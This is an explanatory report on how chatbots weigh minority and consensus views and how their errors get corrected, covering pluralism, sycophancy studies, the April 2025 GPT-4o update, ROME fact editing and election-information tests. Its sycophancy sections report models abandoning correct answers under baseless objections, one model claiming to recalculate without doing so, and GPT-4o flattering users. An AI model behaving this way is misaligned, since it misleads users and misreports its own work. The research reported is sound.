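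- People can use it to fabricate material that discredits a group.
- It can misrepresent people's experiences because it lacks cultural understanding. One image generator, asked for selfies from various historical periods, gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American smile.
- It can give people worse or different information because of their identity or language.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. On repeated prejudice, Kay and colleagues cite tests from January 2023 in which ChatGPT complied with 80 of 100 requests based on known false stories. GPT-4 complied with all 100 when the testers repeated this in March. But the prompts asked for misinformation, so the tests don't show how often the models produced it without being asked. The evidence that answers depend on the language of the question is more direct.

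Epistemic injustice affects what you can infer from a view being rare. Rarity is evidence against a view if many people investigated it and rejected it, but very weak evidence if nobody would listen to the people who held it. A view that was ignored may still be false. In Flint, the residents' complaints were a reason to test the water, and the tests proved them right.

Ramsoomair doubts that a chatbot can notice missing concepts, since it learns from what people have already written. That seems right for experiences nobody has described. But often a small community has words that the wider public lacks, and a search could find them.

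### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a chatbot could represent people who disagree:

- **Overton pluralism:** one answer covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the chatbot can answer faithfully from a particular viewpoint, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy.
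- **Distributional pluralism:** the chatbot gives each answer as often as the members of some chosen population would.

Overton pluralism depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. They count it as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The agreement criteria make sense for values, but they would also count popular errors as reasonable. The belief in learning styles is so widespread that it might even count as correct. Only the evidence criteria should apply to factual claims.

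Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a badly chosen range of views can produce false balance. They suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models at the time struggled to do this.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a broad survey of the field, reports the argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers typically include a few different perspectives. A few perspectives may fall well short of the full range, however. One earlier system therefore consulted several models, each representing a different community, and had another model merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly. With either method, someone still has to decide which views belong in the range.

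Steerable pluralism leaves more of the choice to the user, but the developer has to decide which viewpoints to allow. It also risks caricature, since a single confident answer about what Buddhists think of euthanasia will misrepresent many Buddhists.

Distributional pluralism is useful for surveys. Suppose a researcher wants to test a questionnaire about genetically modified food on simulated Americans before paying real ones. She needs a model that answers "safe" 37% of the time, the share of US adults who gave that answer in the Pew survey.

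If ordinary users asked the same model whether the food is safe, about 63% of them would, by chance, get an answer other than the scientific consensus. Matching the scientists' answers would be better, but 12% of users would still get a different answer, with no sign that it was the less common one. Everyone who asks should get the consensus view, and should also hear about the disagreement if it matters. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues more generally that variation between answers is an error when a question has a correct answer, but desirable when the aim is to represent a varied population.

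Current training methods may also make models worse at matching how people answer surveys. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models with their pre-trained versions on questions from international opinion surveys, and in every comparison the further-trained version matched the real answers less well. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match.

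### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid and stress. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two researchers in Australia, found a bacterium in the stomachs of many ulcer patients and proposed that it caused the ulcers. Most specialists were skeptical. By the mid-1990s, trials had shown that clearing the infection with antibiotics usually stopped ulcers from coming back, and the medical consensus had changed. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

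If chatbots had existed in 1984, a good answer about ulcers would have given the accepted explanation first. It would then have mentioned the bacterium in a sentence or two and explained that doctors could settle the matter by testing whether curing the infection also cured the ulcers. Mill's first argument and the test of suggestive but inconclusive evidence both support this approach. A strict due-weight rule would probably have left the bacterium out, because so few textbooks discussed it.

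Today, a good answer says that most ulcers come from this infection or from anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, and that a doctor can test for the infection and treat it. The old theory needs space only if the user asks about stress or the history.

People remember this example because the dissenters won, so it's easy to draw too much from it. Specialists in 1984 also rejected many ideas that were wrong. But Marshall and Warren had bacteria that other researchers could look for and a prediction they could test. Testability seems a better reason to mention a dissenting view than the number of people who hold it.

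### Vaccines and autism

In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper about 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted it in 2010. Large studies in several countries, including a 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children, have found no increase in autism among vaccinated children compared with unvaccinated ones.

A good answer to whether this vaccine causes autism starts with "no" and describes those studies. It also explains where the claim came from and why it can seem convincing. Parents often first notice signs of autism at around the age when children get the vaccine, so the two will often coincide even if unrelated. Such an answer gives the user the reasons that Mill thought people lose when nobody challenges a belief. Giving supporters of the claim equal space would be false balance.

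Some parents feel that doctors ignored what they saw. They may well be right about when their child changed, and a good answer can say so without accepting that the vaccine was responsible. But unlike the officials in Flint, who dismissed the complaints, researchers took the suspected link seriously and tested it in studies of hundreds of thousands of children. Once a claim has failed a fair test, it isn't unfair to give it little space.

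Sorensen and colleagues' definition, applied literally, would wrongly count the claim as a reasonable answer in a country where much of the population believed in the link. Steerable pluralism is more helpful. Someone preparing for a debate or writing a novel may have a good reason to ask how an opponent of vaccines would argue, and the chatbot can describe the arguments without endorsing them.

### The death penalty

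If a chatbot gave each view space in proportion to how many Americans hold it, opponents of the death penalty would get less than half, but their numbers don't show whether they are right.

If a user asks whether the death penalty is wrong, a good answer gives the best case for each side in terms that side would accept. Supporters of the death penalty might say that some murders are so terrible that only death is a just punishment. Opponents might say that the state should never kill a prisoner, or that courts sometimes convict innocent people. The answer should treat factual questions separately, such as whether executions deter murder and whether race affects sentencing, and include how strong the evidence is on each. A user who wants to reason from a particular religion or philosophy can ask for that.

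Mill's view that the minority side deserves extra encouragement is hard to apply to the death penalty. Opponents are a minority in the United States, but every country in the European Union has abolished it. A chatbot that favored the local minority view might have to favor opponents for American users and supporters for European ones. Giving each side roughly equal space avoids this, at least for the two main positions.

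Evidence can't determine which moral views are reasonable, so whoever writes a provider's neutrality rules has to decide which ones to include. Few Americans would expect an answer to discuss execution for blasphemy as a reasonable option, yet some countries' laws allow it.

### An airstrike in two languages

Kay and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, or Northern Kurdish. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew. In one case, it was more likely to deny that a strike had happened when asked in Hebrew.

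Only one death toll can be correct, so this is a factual dispute, even though people's loyalties affect what they believe. The gap between the answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. An attacker has a motive to understate the deaths and an opponent has a motive to exaggerate them, and there's no particular reason to trust the average.

A good answer would have the same content in Turkish and Kurmanji. It would start with whatever both sides agree on, such as the date and place. It would then give each death toll, say who produced it and how they could have known, and say whether anyone independent had investigated. Whether the dead were fighters or civilians is a separate dispute and needs its own evidence. If the chatbot uses retrieval, it should search in both languages, whichever one the user writes in.

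Counting articles would favor the Turkish account because far more people publish in Turkish. This is partly because Turkish law banned publishing in Kurdish from 1983 to 1991. A chatbot that relies on published sources can therefore prolong the effects of the ban, and Mill's objections to suppression apply again even though the ban ended decades ago.

However, giving the Kurmanji sources extra weight to make up for this could spread a false count. Counting independent witnesses would be better. A list of the dead by name, compiled by neighbors who knew them, could be better evidence than 50 articles that repeat one ministry's statement. But if nobody recorded the names at the time, there may be no good way to recover them. The chatbot can then say that the record is thin and explain why, which is more honest than giving either number as fact.

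### Where the standards still conflict

Some of the conflict between Mill and the critics of false balance disappears if a chatbot always says how well supported a minority view is. Mill wanted people to be able to hear minority views, while the critics object to making them look as well supported as the majority view. A sentence such as "a few researchers disagree, but larger studies have not confirmed their results" can satisfy both.

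That still leaves the problem of which views to mention. Suppose that 50 unorthodox claims about treating a disease each have one serious paper behind them, and that one of the 50 will turn out to be right. If the chatbot mentions them all, it gives users 49 false leads, however carefully it words them. If it mentions none, nobody learns about the correct one from the chatbot. Mill's first argument is about the harm of missing a truth, and due weight mainly guards against the harm of spreading errors. Neither provides a way to compare these harms.

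The comparison also depends on who is asking. A newly diagnosed patient could be harmed by hearing about 49 treatments that don't work, especially if trying one delays a treatment that does. A patient who has tried every standard treatment might want the whole list, and a researcher looking for something to test almost certainly would.

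## How a wrong answer gets corrected

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for help with a lesson, and it tells her that students learn better when teaching matches their learning styles. She could object in the conversation or give the answer a bad rating. Someone else could correct a web page that the chatbot relies on, or publish a test that exposes the mistake. The provider could change the chatbot itself.

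| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection in the conversation | The user | The model, in its next reply | That user | Until the conversation ends, or longer if the chatbot saves it |
| Rating or report | Any user | The provider | Nobody, unless the provider acts on it | As long as the provider's repair |
| Web page or Wikipedia edit | The page's owner, or almost anyone on Wikipedia | The owner or other editors | Users whose questions lead the chatbot to that page | As long as the edit survives and search engines find it |
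| Filter or new instructions | The provider | The provider | Everyone who uses that app | Until the provider removes it |
| Editing or retraining the model | The provider, or anyone who has the model's weights | The same people | Everyone who uses the new version | Until another version replaces it |
| Outside test | Researchers, journalists or campaigners | The provider | Readers of the test, and all users if the provider acts | As long as the provider's repair |

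The routes that an ordinary user controls reach the fewest people.

### Objecting in the conversation

If the teacher replies that she has read otherwise, her objection becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next answer. The numbers inside the model stay the same, so the next teacher who asks will probably get the original claim. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations with that user. A saved correction could last for months, but it would help only the teacher who made it, and a chatbot can save a mistaken belief just as easily.

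Ideally, a model would give up its wrong answers when someone offers evidence and keep its right answers when someone merely disagrees. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviors separately in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a particular wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a short note containing evidence for the right answer.

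Averaged over four sets of questions, the mistaken objection overturned between 17% and 74% of right answers, depending on the model. The evidence corrected between 54% and 64% of wrong ones. But the results were much worse on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, than on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works:

| Model | Right answers lost to a mistaken objection (TruthfulQA) | Wrong answers corrected by evidence (TruthfulQA) | Wrong answers corrected by evidence (PopQA) |
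|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 16% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 17% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 15% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 7% | 59% |

On popular misconceptions, then, a baseless objection worked more than twice as often as a well-founded one.

Differences in the notes probably explain part of the gap between the two tests. For a PopQA question about which state has Magdeburg as its capital, the note gave the answer. For a TruthfulQA question about the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile, the note gave the areas of Nauru and Monaco and left the model to work out the answer. Still, real evidence against a popular myth, such as a review of learning-styles experiments, often takes more interpretation than an encyclopedia entry about a capital city.

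Larger models can do better. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 controlled exchanges. They also ran matching exchanges without the objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In one task, the models had to follow two counters through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one ended above a certain number.

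Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. Under a mild challenge, it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those replies with working ended up correct.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, did the opposite. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one exchange, it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the correct side. After the objection, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Many tests of sycophancy report only how often a model changes its answer, which would hide the difference between these two models. *Don't Blame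 The Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only changes from right to wrong, because a change in the other direction isn't clearly an error.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between caving to a challenge and self-correction depends on how much the model may write before it answers. If the model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can help, but only to the extent that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

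Unlike a calculation, a popular myth such as the one about learning styles doesn't contain everything you need to check it, so thinking again helps only if the model has also learned about the evidence against it. The chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested apparently had, since they usually rejected myths when the question was direct. Asking them what experiments have found would probably be enough to correct them. A model that has learned only the myth is likely to repeat it, perhaps with a longer explanation.

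A longer explanation can also make a mistake harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 complete workings with an error in one round. When challenged in two different ways, it corrected the answer in 57% and 38% of replies, which was 29 and 41 percentage points lower than when it had only a wrong value. The experiment was small, with 21 groups of problems, and the effect might not apply to explanations in prose.

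### How to object, and who is objecting

The wording of an objection can strongly affect a chatbot's next answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined a widely used benchmark and found that naming an answer in the objection made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give that answer. Asking for the evidence without saying what you expect is probably a better way to check a reply.

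However, no single wording is neutral for every model. On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion changed the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini by 38 points, while a mild challenge that named no answer changed them by only 5. For Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion changed verdicts by 13 points and the mild challenge by 22. The opposing opinion hardly changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts. These questions had no agreed right answers, so the figures measure how easily the models changed their verdicts, not how often they were wrong. Models also changed their verdicts much more on questions they had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly.

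Claims of authority have a similar effect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that they made models defer more, whether the first answer was right or wrong. On learning styles, a chatbot that defers to experienced teachers will mostly defer to people who believe the myth.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* also reports more encouraging results. When challenged, models changed their answers more often if the first answer was wrong, and reasoning step by step helped them keep right answers more than wrong ones.

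Developers can also train a model to resist mistaken objections, but it may then resist valid ones. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to keep its right answers on a set of fact-checking questions, it abandoned them 33 points less often, but it also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training both skills together worked better, though in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, they still didn't both improve. The researchers found that many of the same parts of the network drive both behaviors, which would explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

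### Ratings, reports and paid reviewers

If the teacher clicks the thumbs-down button, the answer on her screen doesn't change, but OpenAI has used such ratings in training. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), software scored the model's answers using several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked them. One signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

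A thumbs-down doesn't identify the false sentence, and it might only mean that the answer was too long. The provider could learn more by having someone read the conversation. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the news site 404 Media found that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real chats and rate the replies. The project's internal name is Lily. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what the chatbot has saved about the user. A program removes personal details first, although OpenAI says it can miss some.

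Other providers do something similar. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats from users who have switched on a setting that allows it. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats.

A paid reviewer could look up the research on learning styles, which the thumbs-down button can't do. But reviewers need enough time, instructions to check the claim and some idea that it needs checking. Those who already believe in learning styles have no obvious reason to look. If most of them reward the false answer, preference training can make it nearly universal. (An invented study is a better target, because a reviewer who searches for it will find nothing, whatever they believe about learning styles.)

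### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

Users' ratings had contributed to the problem in two ways. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings also helped the update pass its review. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the results of the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

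The company noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the chatbot's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours. The bad update lasted only a few days, but the company made the decisions to release and withdraw it, and a user who complained on Friday could only hope that enough other people would complain too.

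In an early assessment of its own mistake, OpenAI says that several changes may have combined to cause it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery, but it probably wouldn't expose a popular myth like learning styles, since a teacher can be satisfied for years with lesson plans built around them.

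The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. Those changes matter more for majority-driven errors because they let a few informed testers overrule many satisfied users.

### Correcting a page the chatbot reads

People can sometimes correct a chatbot without the provider's help by changing the web pages it finds. If the teacher's chatbot took its claim from a school district's website, the district can fix the page. On Wikipedia, almost anyone can edit most articles, though other editors may undo a change that lacks good sources.

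After a page is corrected, a search engine must visit it again and store the new text. The chatbot must then search the web, find that page and write an answer that agrees with it. If all of that happens, the chatbot could give a better answer within days. But the trained model hasn't changed, and the old claim can come back when the model answers without searching or when another page ranks higher. A later model might learn from the corrected page during pre-training, but that page will be one document among a great many.

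This works best when one source has final authority. A county election office decides where its polling places are, so its corrected page is the best evidence available. A missing page is a bigger problem. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* warns that when official information isn't online in a form that software can read, chatbots still answer, using whatever other sources they have. This reliance on other sources also lets people plant false claims where good pages are scarce.

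Democracy Works, a US nonprofit, tries to avoid these problems by giving election data directly to AI companies. According to its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On*, some chatbots answer from the data and others use it to send people to a reliable website. Anchor Change, a newsletter, reported that ChatGPT would start using the data in the fall of 2026, along with live vote counts from the Associated Press. A correction to the shared data could reach every chatbot that uses it.

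No such office exists to correct claims about learning styles. Most of the papers that Newton found endorsed the idea, and journals don't usually retract a paper because it started from a weak premise. Correcting one web page would leave all those papers in place, so a chatbot that looked for agreement among its sources would still find plenty of support for the idea.

### Filters and instructions

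The provider can act much faster than someone correcting web pages one at a time. It can add an output filter, which is separate software that checks the chatbot's reply and blocks or replaces it. Filters suit things that should never appear, such as a particular person's home address. They suit popular myths less well, because the true answer and the false one use most of the same words. A crude filter on "learning styles" would also block an answer that explains the evidence. The provider could use a second language model to judge the claim, but that model may have learned the same myth.

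New instructions are more flexible. In the study by Richter and colleagues, a request to correct unsupported assumptions removed most of the errors on loaded questions. A provider could put a similar request in the chatbot's standing instructions, so that it applied to every question without anyone having to know that learning styles are a myth. The request wouldn't always work, since some errors remained in the study. It also can't supply evidence that the model never learned, although the provider could tell the chatbot to search for that evidence.

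Instructions and filters apply to a particular product. Another company's app built on the same model may not have them, and the provider can remove them as quickly as it added them.

### Editing a fact inside the model

Researchers have also tried to change individual facts in a model's weights without retraining it. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. They fed a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its internal representation of the subject, and restored small pieces to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". The most important pieces were often in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name.

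ROME treats part of one such layer as a table that a model looks things up in. A list of numbers k represents the subject, and multiplying it by the table of weights W gives another list, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To change the fact, you first find the list v that would make the model give the new answer. The edited table is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

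where C records how the lists for many other subjects typically vary. If you multiply W′ by k, you get exactly v, so the edited subject now leads to the new answer. For another subject, the change depends on how much its list overlaps with k after the adjustment by C. Subjects with little overlap hardly change.

In the best-known demonstration, a method called ROME edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In tests of such edits on the model GPT-2 XL, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one on about 96% of reworded prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it rated the correct answer as more likely than the inserted one about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edits. A follow-up method, MEMIT, could insert thousands of facts at once.

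Later tests examined the wider effects of an edit. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, and should not say that a tourist in Paris can walk to it. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often got such consequences wrong. Putting the new fact in front of the question worked better overall than the editing methods they tried. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits to the same model, one after another. The model gradually lost earlier edits, then abruptly lost other abilities too. Newer methods are meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, and some allow many more edits.

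The learning-styles myth would be hard to correct even with a method that had no side effects. ROME changes what a model links to one named subject, such as the city where a tower stands. But the learning-styles claim can appear in a request about "visual learners", a lesson plan with separate activities for each type, or advice to a struggling student, and changing one link probably wouldn't correct all of these. The model may also have already learned the evidence against the myth, in which case it needs to be made to use that evidence.

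Retraining works better for a claim that takes many forms. The provider can write examples in which the chatbot helps with the lesson, explains that the evidence for learning styles is weak, and suggests activities that all students can use. If the training generalizes, the correction will also apply to questions that the examples don't cover. But retraining takes longer than changing an instruction, and a change that looks good alone can do harm when combined with others, as may have happened with GPT-4o. Restoring an old version is a safe way to remove a new fault, but it is unlikely to help here because learning styles were a popular myth long before GPT-4o.

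### Testing from outside: the 2026 elections

People outside a company can show that its model needs fixing, even though they can't fix it themselves. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search. The test used questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races.

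Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or contained a factual error, and 5.9% could have misled voters, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave false or outdated information about a third of the time, Copilot about a quarter and ChatGPT about a tenth.

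NPR published the companies' replies in a November 2026 report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

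Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) raise it about their own test in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report, warning that developer interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. But if Claude's website gave similar answers, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Gardner doesn't give separate figures for the two interfaces, so it is hard to tell how similar the results were.

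In its June 2026 test, the institute asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something important, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%. These results seem to support the nonprofit's ranking, but they can't settle the dispute because the institute also reached Claude through the developer interface.

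You also can't compare the two error rates directly. The institute chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and it asked each question only once in each language. It also marked an answer down for leaving out a deadline or an exception, even if everything in the answer was true.

Both tests found worse results in Spanish. In the institute's test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A provider that checks a correction only in English may therefore miss the users who most need the correction.

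Few of the mistakes in these tests seem to be popular myths. Many were old dates and rules, and DeepSeek's model gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers even though it could search the web. Meta's chatbot twice put Election Day on November 4 instead of November 3. The models did much better with famous falsehoods than with obscure deadlines. When the institute asked leading questions based on well-known false claims, such as those about noncitizen voting or rigged machines, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time.

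Outside testers can reach far more people than a user who objects in one conversation. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about four in ten US adults said they use chatbots to search for information. But the testers' influence depends on how the company responds. Asking Copilot the same questions again would show whether Microsoft's repair worked, and asking them after each later update would show whether it lasted.

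### When most people share the mistake

The institute's researchers wrote the correct answers before grading anything, using official election websites and news of recent court cases rather than voters' beliefs. An outside test can expose an error that comes from majority opinion only if its answer key is based on evidence. A test on learning styles would need a key based on studies of whether matching lessons to styles helps. If a panel of teachers wrote the key instead, the chatbot would lose points for correct answers.

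User ratings also fail if most raters believe the myth, because collecting more ratings only makes the wrong result more certain. Trials that compare two versions of a chatbot by how much users like them have the same weakness, and so do objections from users if the model gives way to whoever disagrees. Requiring agreement between groups that usually disagree, as X does in its Community Notes, wouldn't help if all the groups believe the myth.

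A user can correct the error in her own conversation by citing a good review of the evidence, if the model responds to the evidence rather than to her tone. To correct it for everyone, the provider has to accept that the most popular answer is wrong. It can then change the chatbot's instructions within hours, tell it which kinds of source to prefer, and retrain the model later. Its ratings will probably fall for a while, because many teachers will click thumbs-down on the correction.

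## Who decides when the correction is disputed

When a provider overrules a popular answer, the users who object are sometimes right. If people disagree about a correction, the decision may fall to the provider's staff, the company's owner, a government or the public. Any of them can fix a common error that the others would miss, but can also replace a true statement with a false one.

### The providers' rules

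The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, treats factual and moral questions differently (OpenAI, 2025). On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should favor the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, customs and cultural views without taking a side. Violations of fundamental human rights are an exception, so the model should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

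OpenAI says that when a subject has several significant views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's due weight policy. But acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they do on learning styles. The rule for factual questions favors the evidence in that case, provided that the model recognizes the question as factual. OpenAI also doesn't say whose acceptance counts, which matters on subjects like genetically modified food, where scientists and the public have very different views.

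OpenAI says the model shouldn't change the subject to avoid a polarizing topic. It considers refusing to discuss one an agenda in itself, because silence favors the status quo, and gives the Tiananmen protests as an example. The model should also argue for almost any position on request, so a user who asks for a minority view should get an argument for it.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are similar. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a professional who deals with the public and doesn't volunteer political opinions. They write that Claude should stay accurate on politically sensitive subjects, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

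How the rules apply depends largely on whose consensus counts. In 1984, specialists largely agreed that bacteria did not cause stomach ulcers, so neither company's rules would clearly have required a chatbot to mention the bacterial theory. A user who had already heard of Marshall and Warren could have asked for their side.

A company that builds its own product on either model can change these default rules. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, however, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) promises that the company will never use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise the chatbot's objectivity.

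The provider's staff have advantages in deciding disputes because they can read the research on a claim, write down their reasons and correct the chatbot for everyone within hours. Publishing the rules also helps outsiders tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or followed policy. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from many departments approve the final version. The company also takes public feedback, but its employees decide what to do with it. Anthropic names the constitution's main authors but doesn't set out who must approve a change.

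The weakness is that one company decides which questions are settled, trains the model to match and usually grades the result. It also has a reason to treat a settled question as open if the right answer would annoy many of its customers.

A model may not follow a rule even when its provider has written one. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, reported significant gaps between models' behavior and their own providers' published rules. OpenAI released its own compliance tests in March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The company says its newer models comply better, although it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after their release.

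### What the neutrality tests count as neutral

Both companies have published tests of political neutrality, and the tests reward different behavior. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One question about the US border complains of "racist border militarization", while another claims that the country "is being invaded". A second model, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer and looks for five faults:

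- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond correcting the facts
- repeating and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate views
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions and did worse on emotional ones. Strongly liberal questions moved the answers further from neutral than strongly conservative ones did.

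*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, an article about the test, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and only lists behaviors it wants to stop. A list of behaviors can be a usable definition, but this one takes the hardest decision for granted. To spot one-sided coverage, the grader must already know which questions have several legitimate views. Those questions include how fast to cut emissions, but not whether humans are warming the climate. People who dispute a correction often disagree about which questions qualify, so a good score can't show that the company classified them correctly.

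OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most conversations are not about politics. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The test leaves out web search, where the choice of sources can tilt an answer even if the wording is neutral.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy, and compares the replies. The pair counts as even-handed if both replies are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, and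 Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The test ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual standing instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5's score may not apply to ChatGPT.

Suppose a chatbot enthusiastically agrees with whoever is asking. It writes an angry left-wing reply to an angry left-wing question and an equally angry right-wing reply to the opposite one. Anthropic's main measure could give it full marks, because the two replies match. OpenAI's test would penalize both of them for amplifying the user's language. (Anthropic separately counts how often replies acknowledge the other side, which Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did 35% of the time.)

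Matching replies can also be a mistake when one side has stronger evidence. Some of the requests ask the model what research supports a position. If good studies support one side and hardly any support the other, accurate replies should differ in the strength of the evidence they present, and a grader looking for symmetry could mark the model down for that difference.

Graders don't always agree on whether a pair of chatbot replies is even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seemed to put more emphasis than GPT-5 on whether the two replies had comparable substance and presentation. Models also tend to share mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't make them better judges than people.

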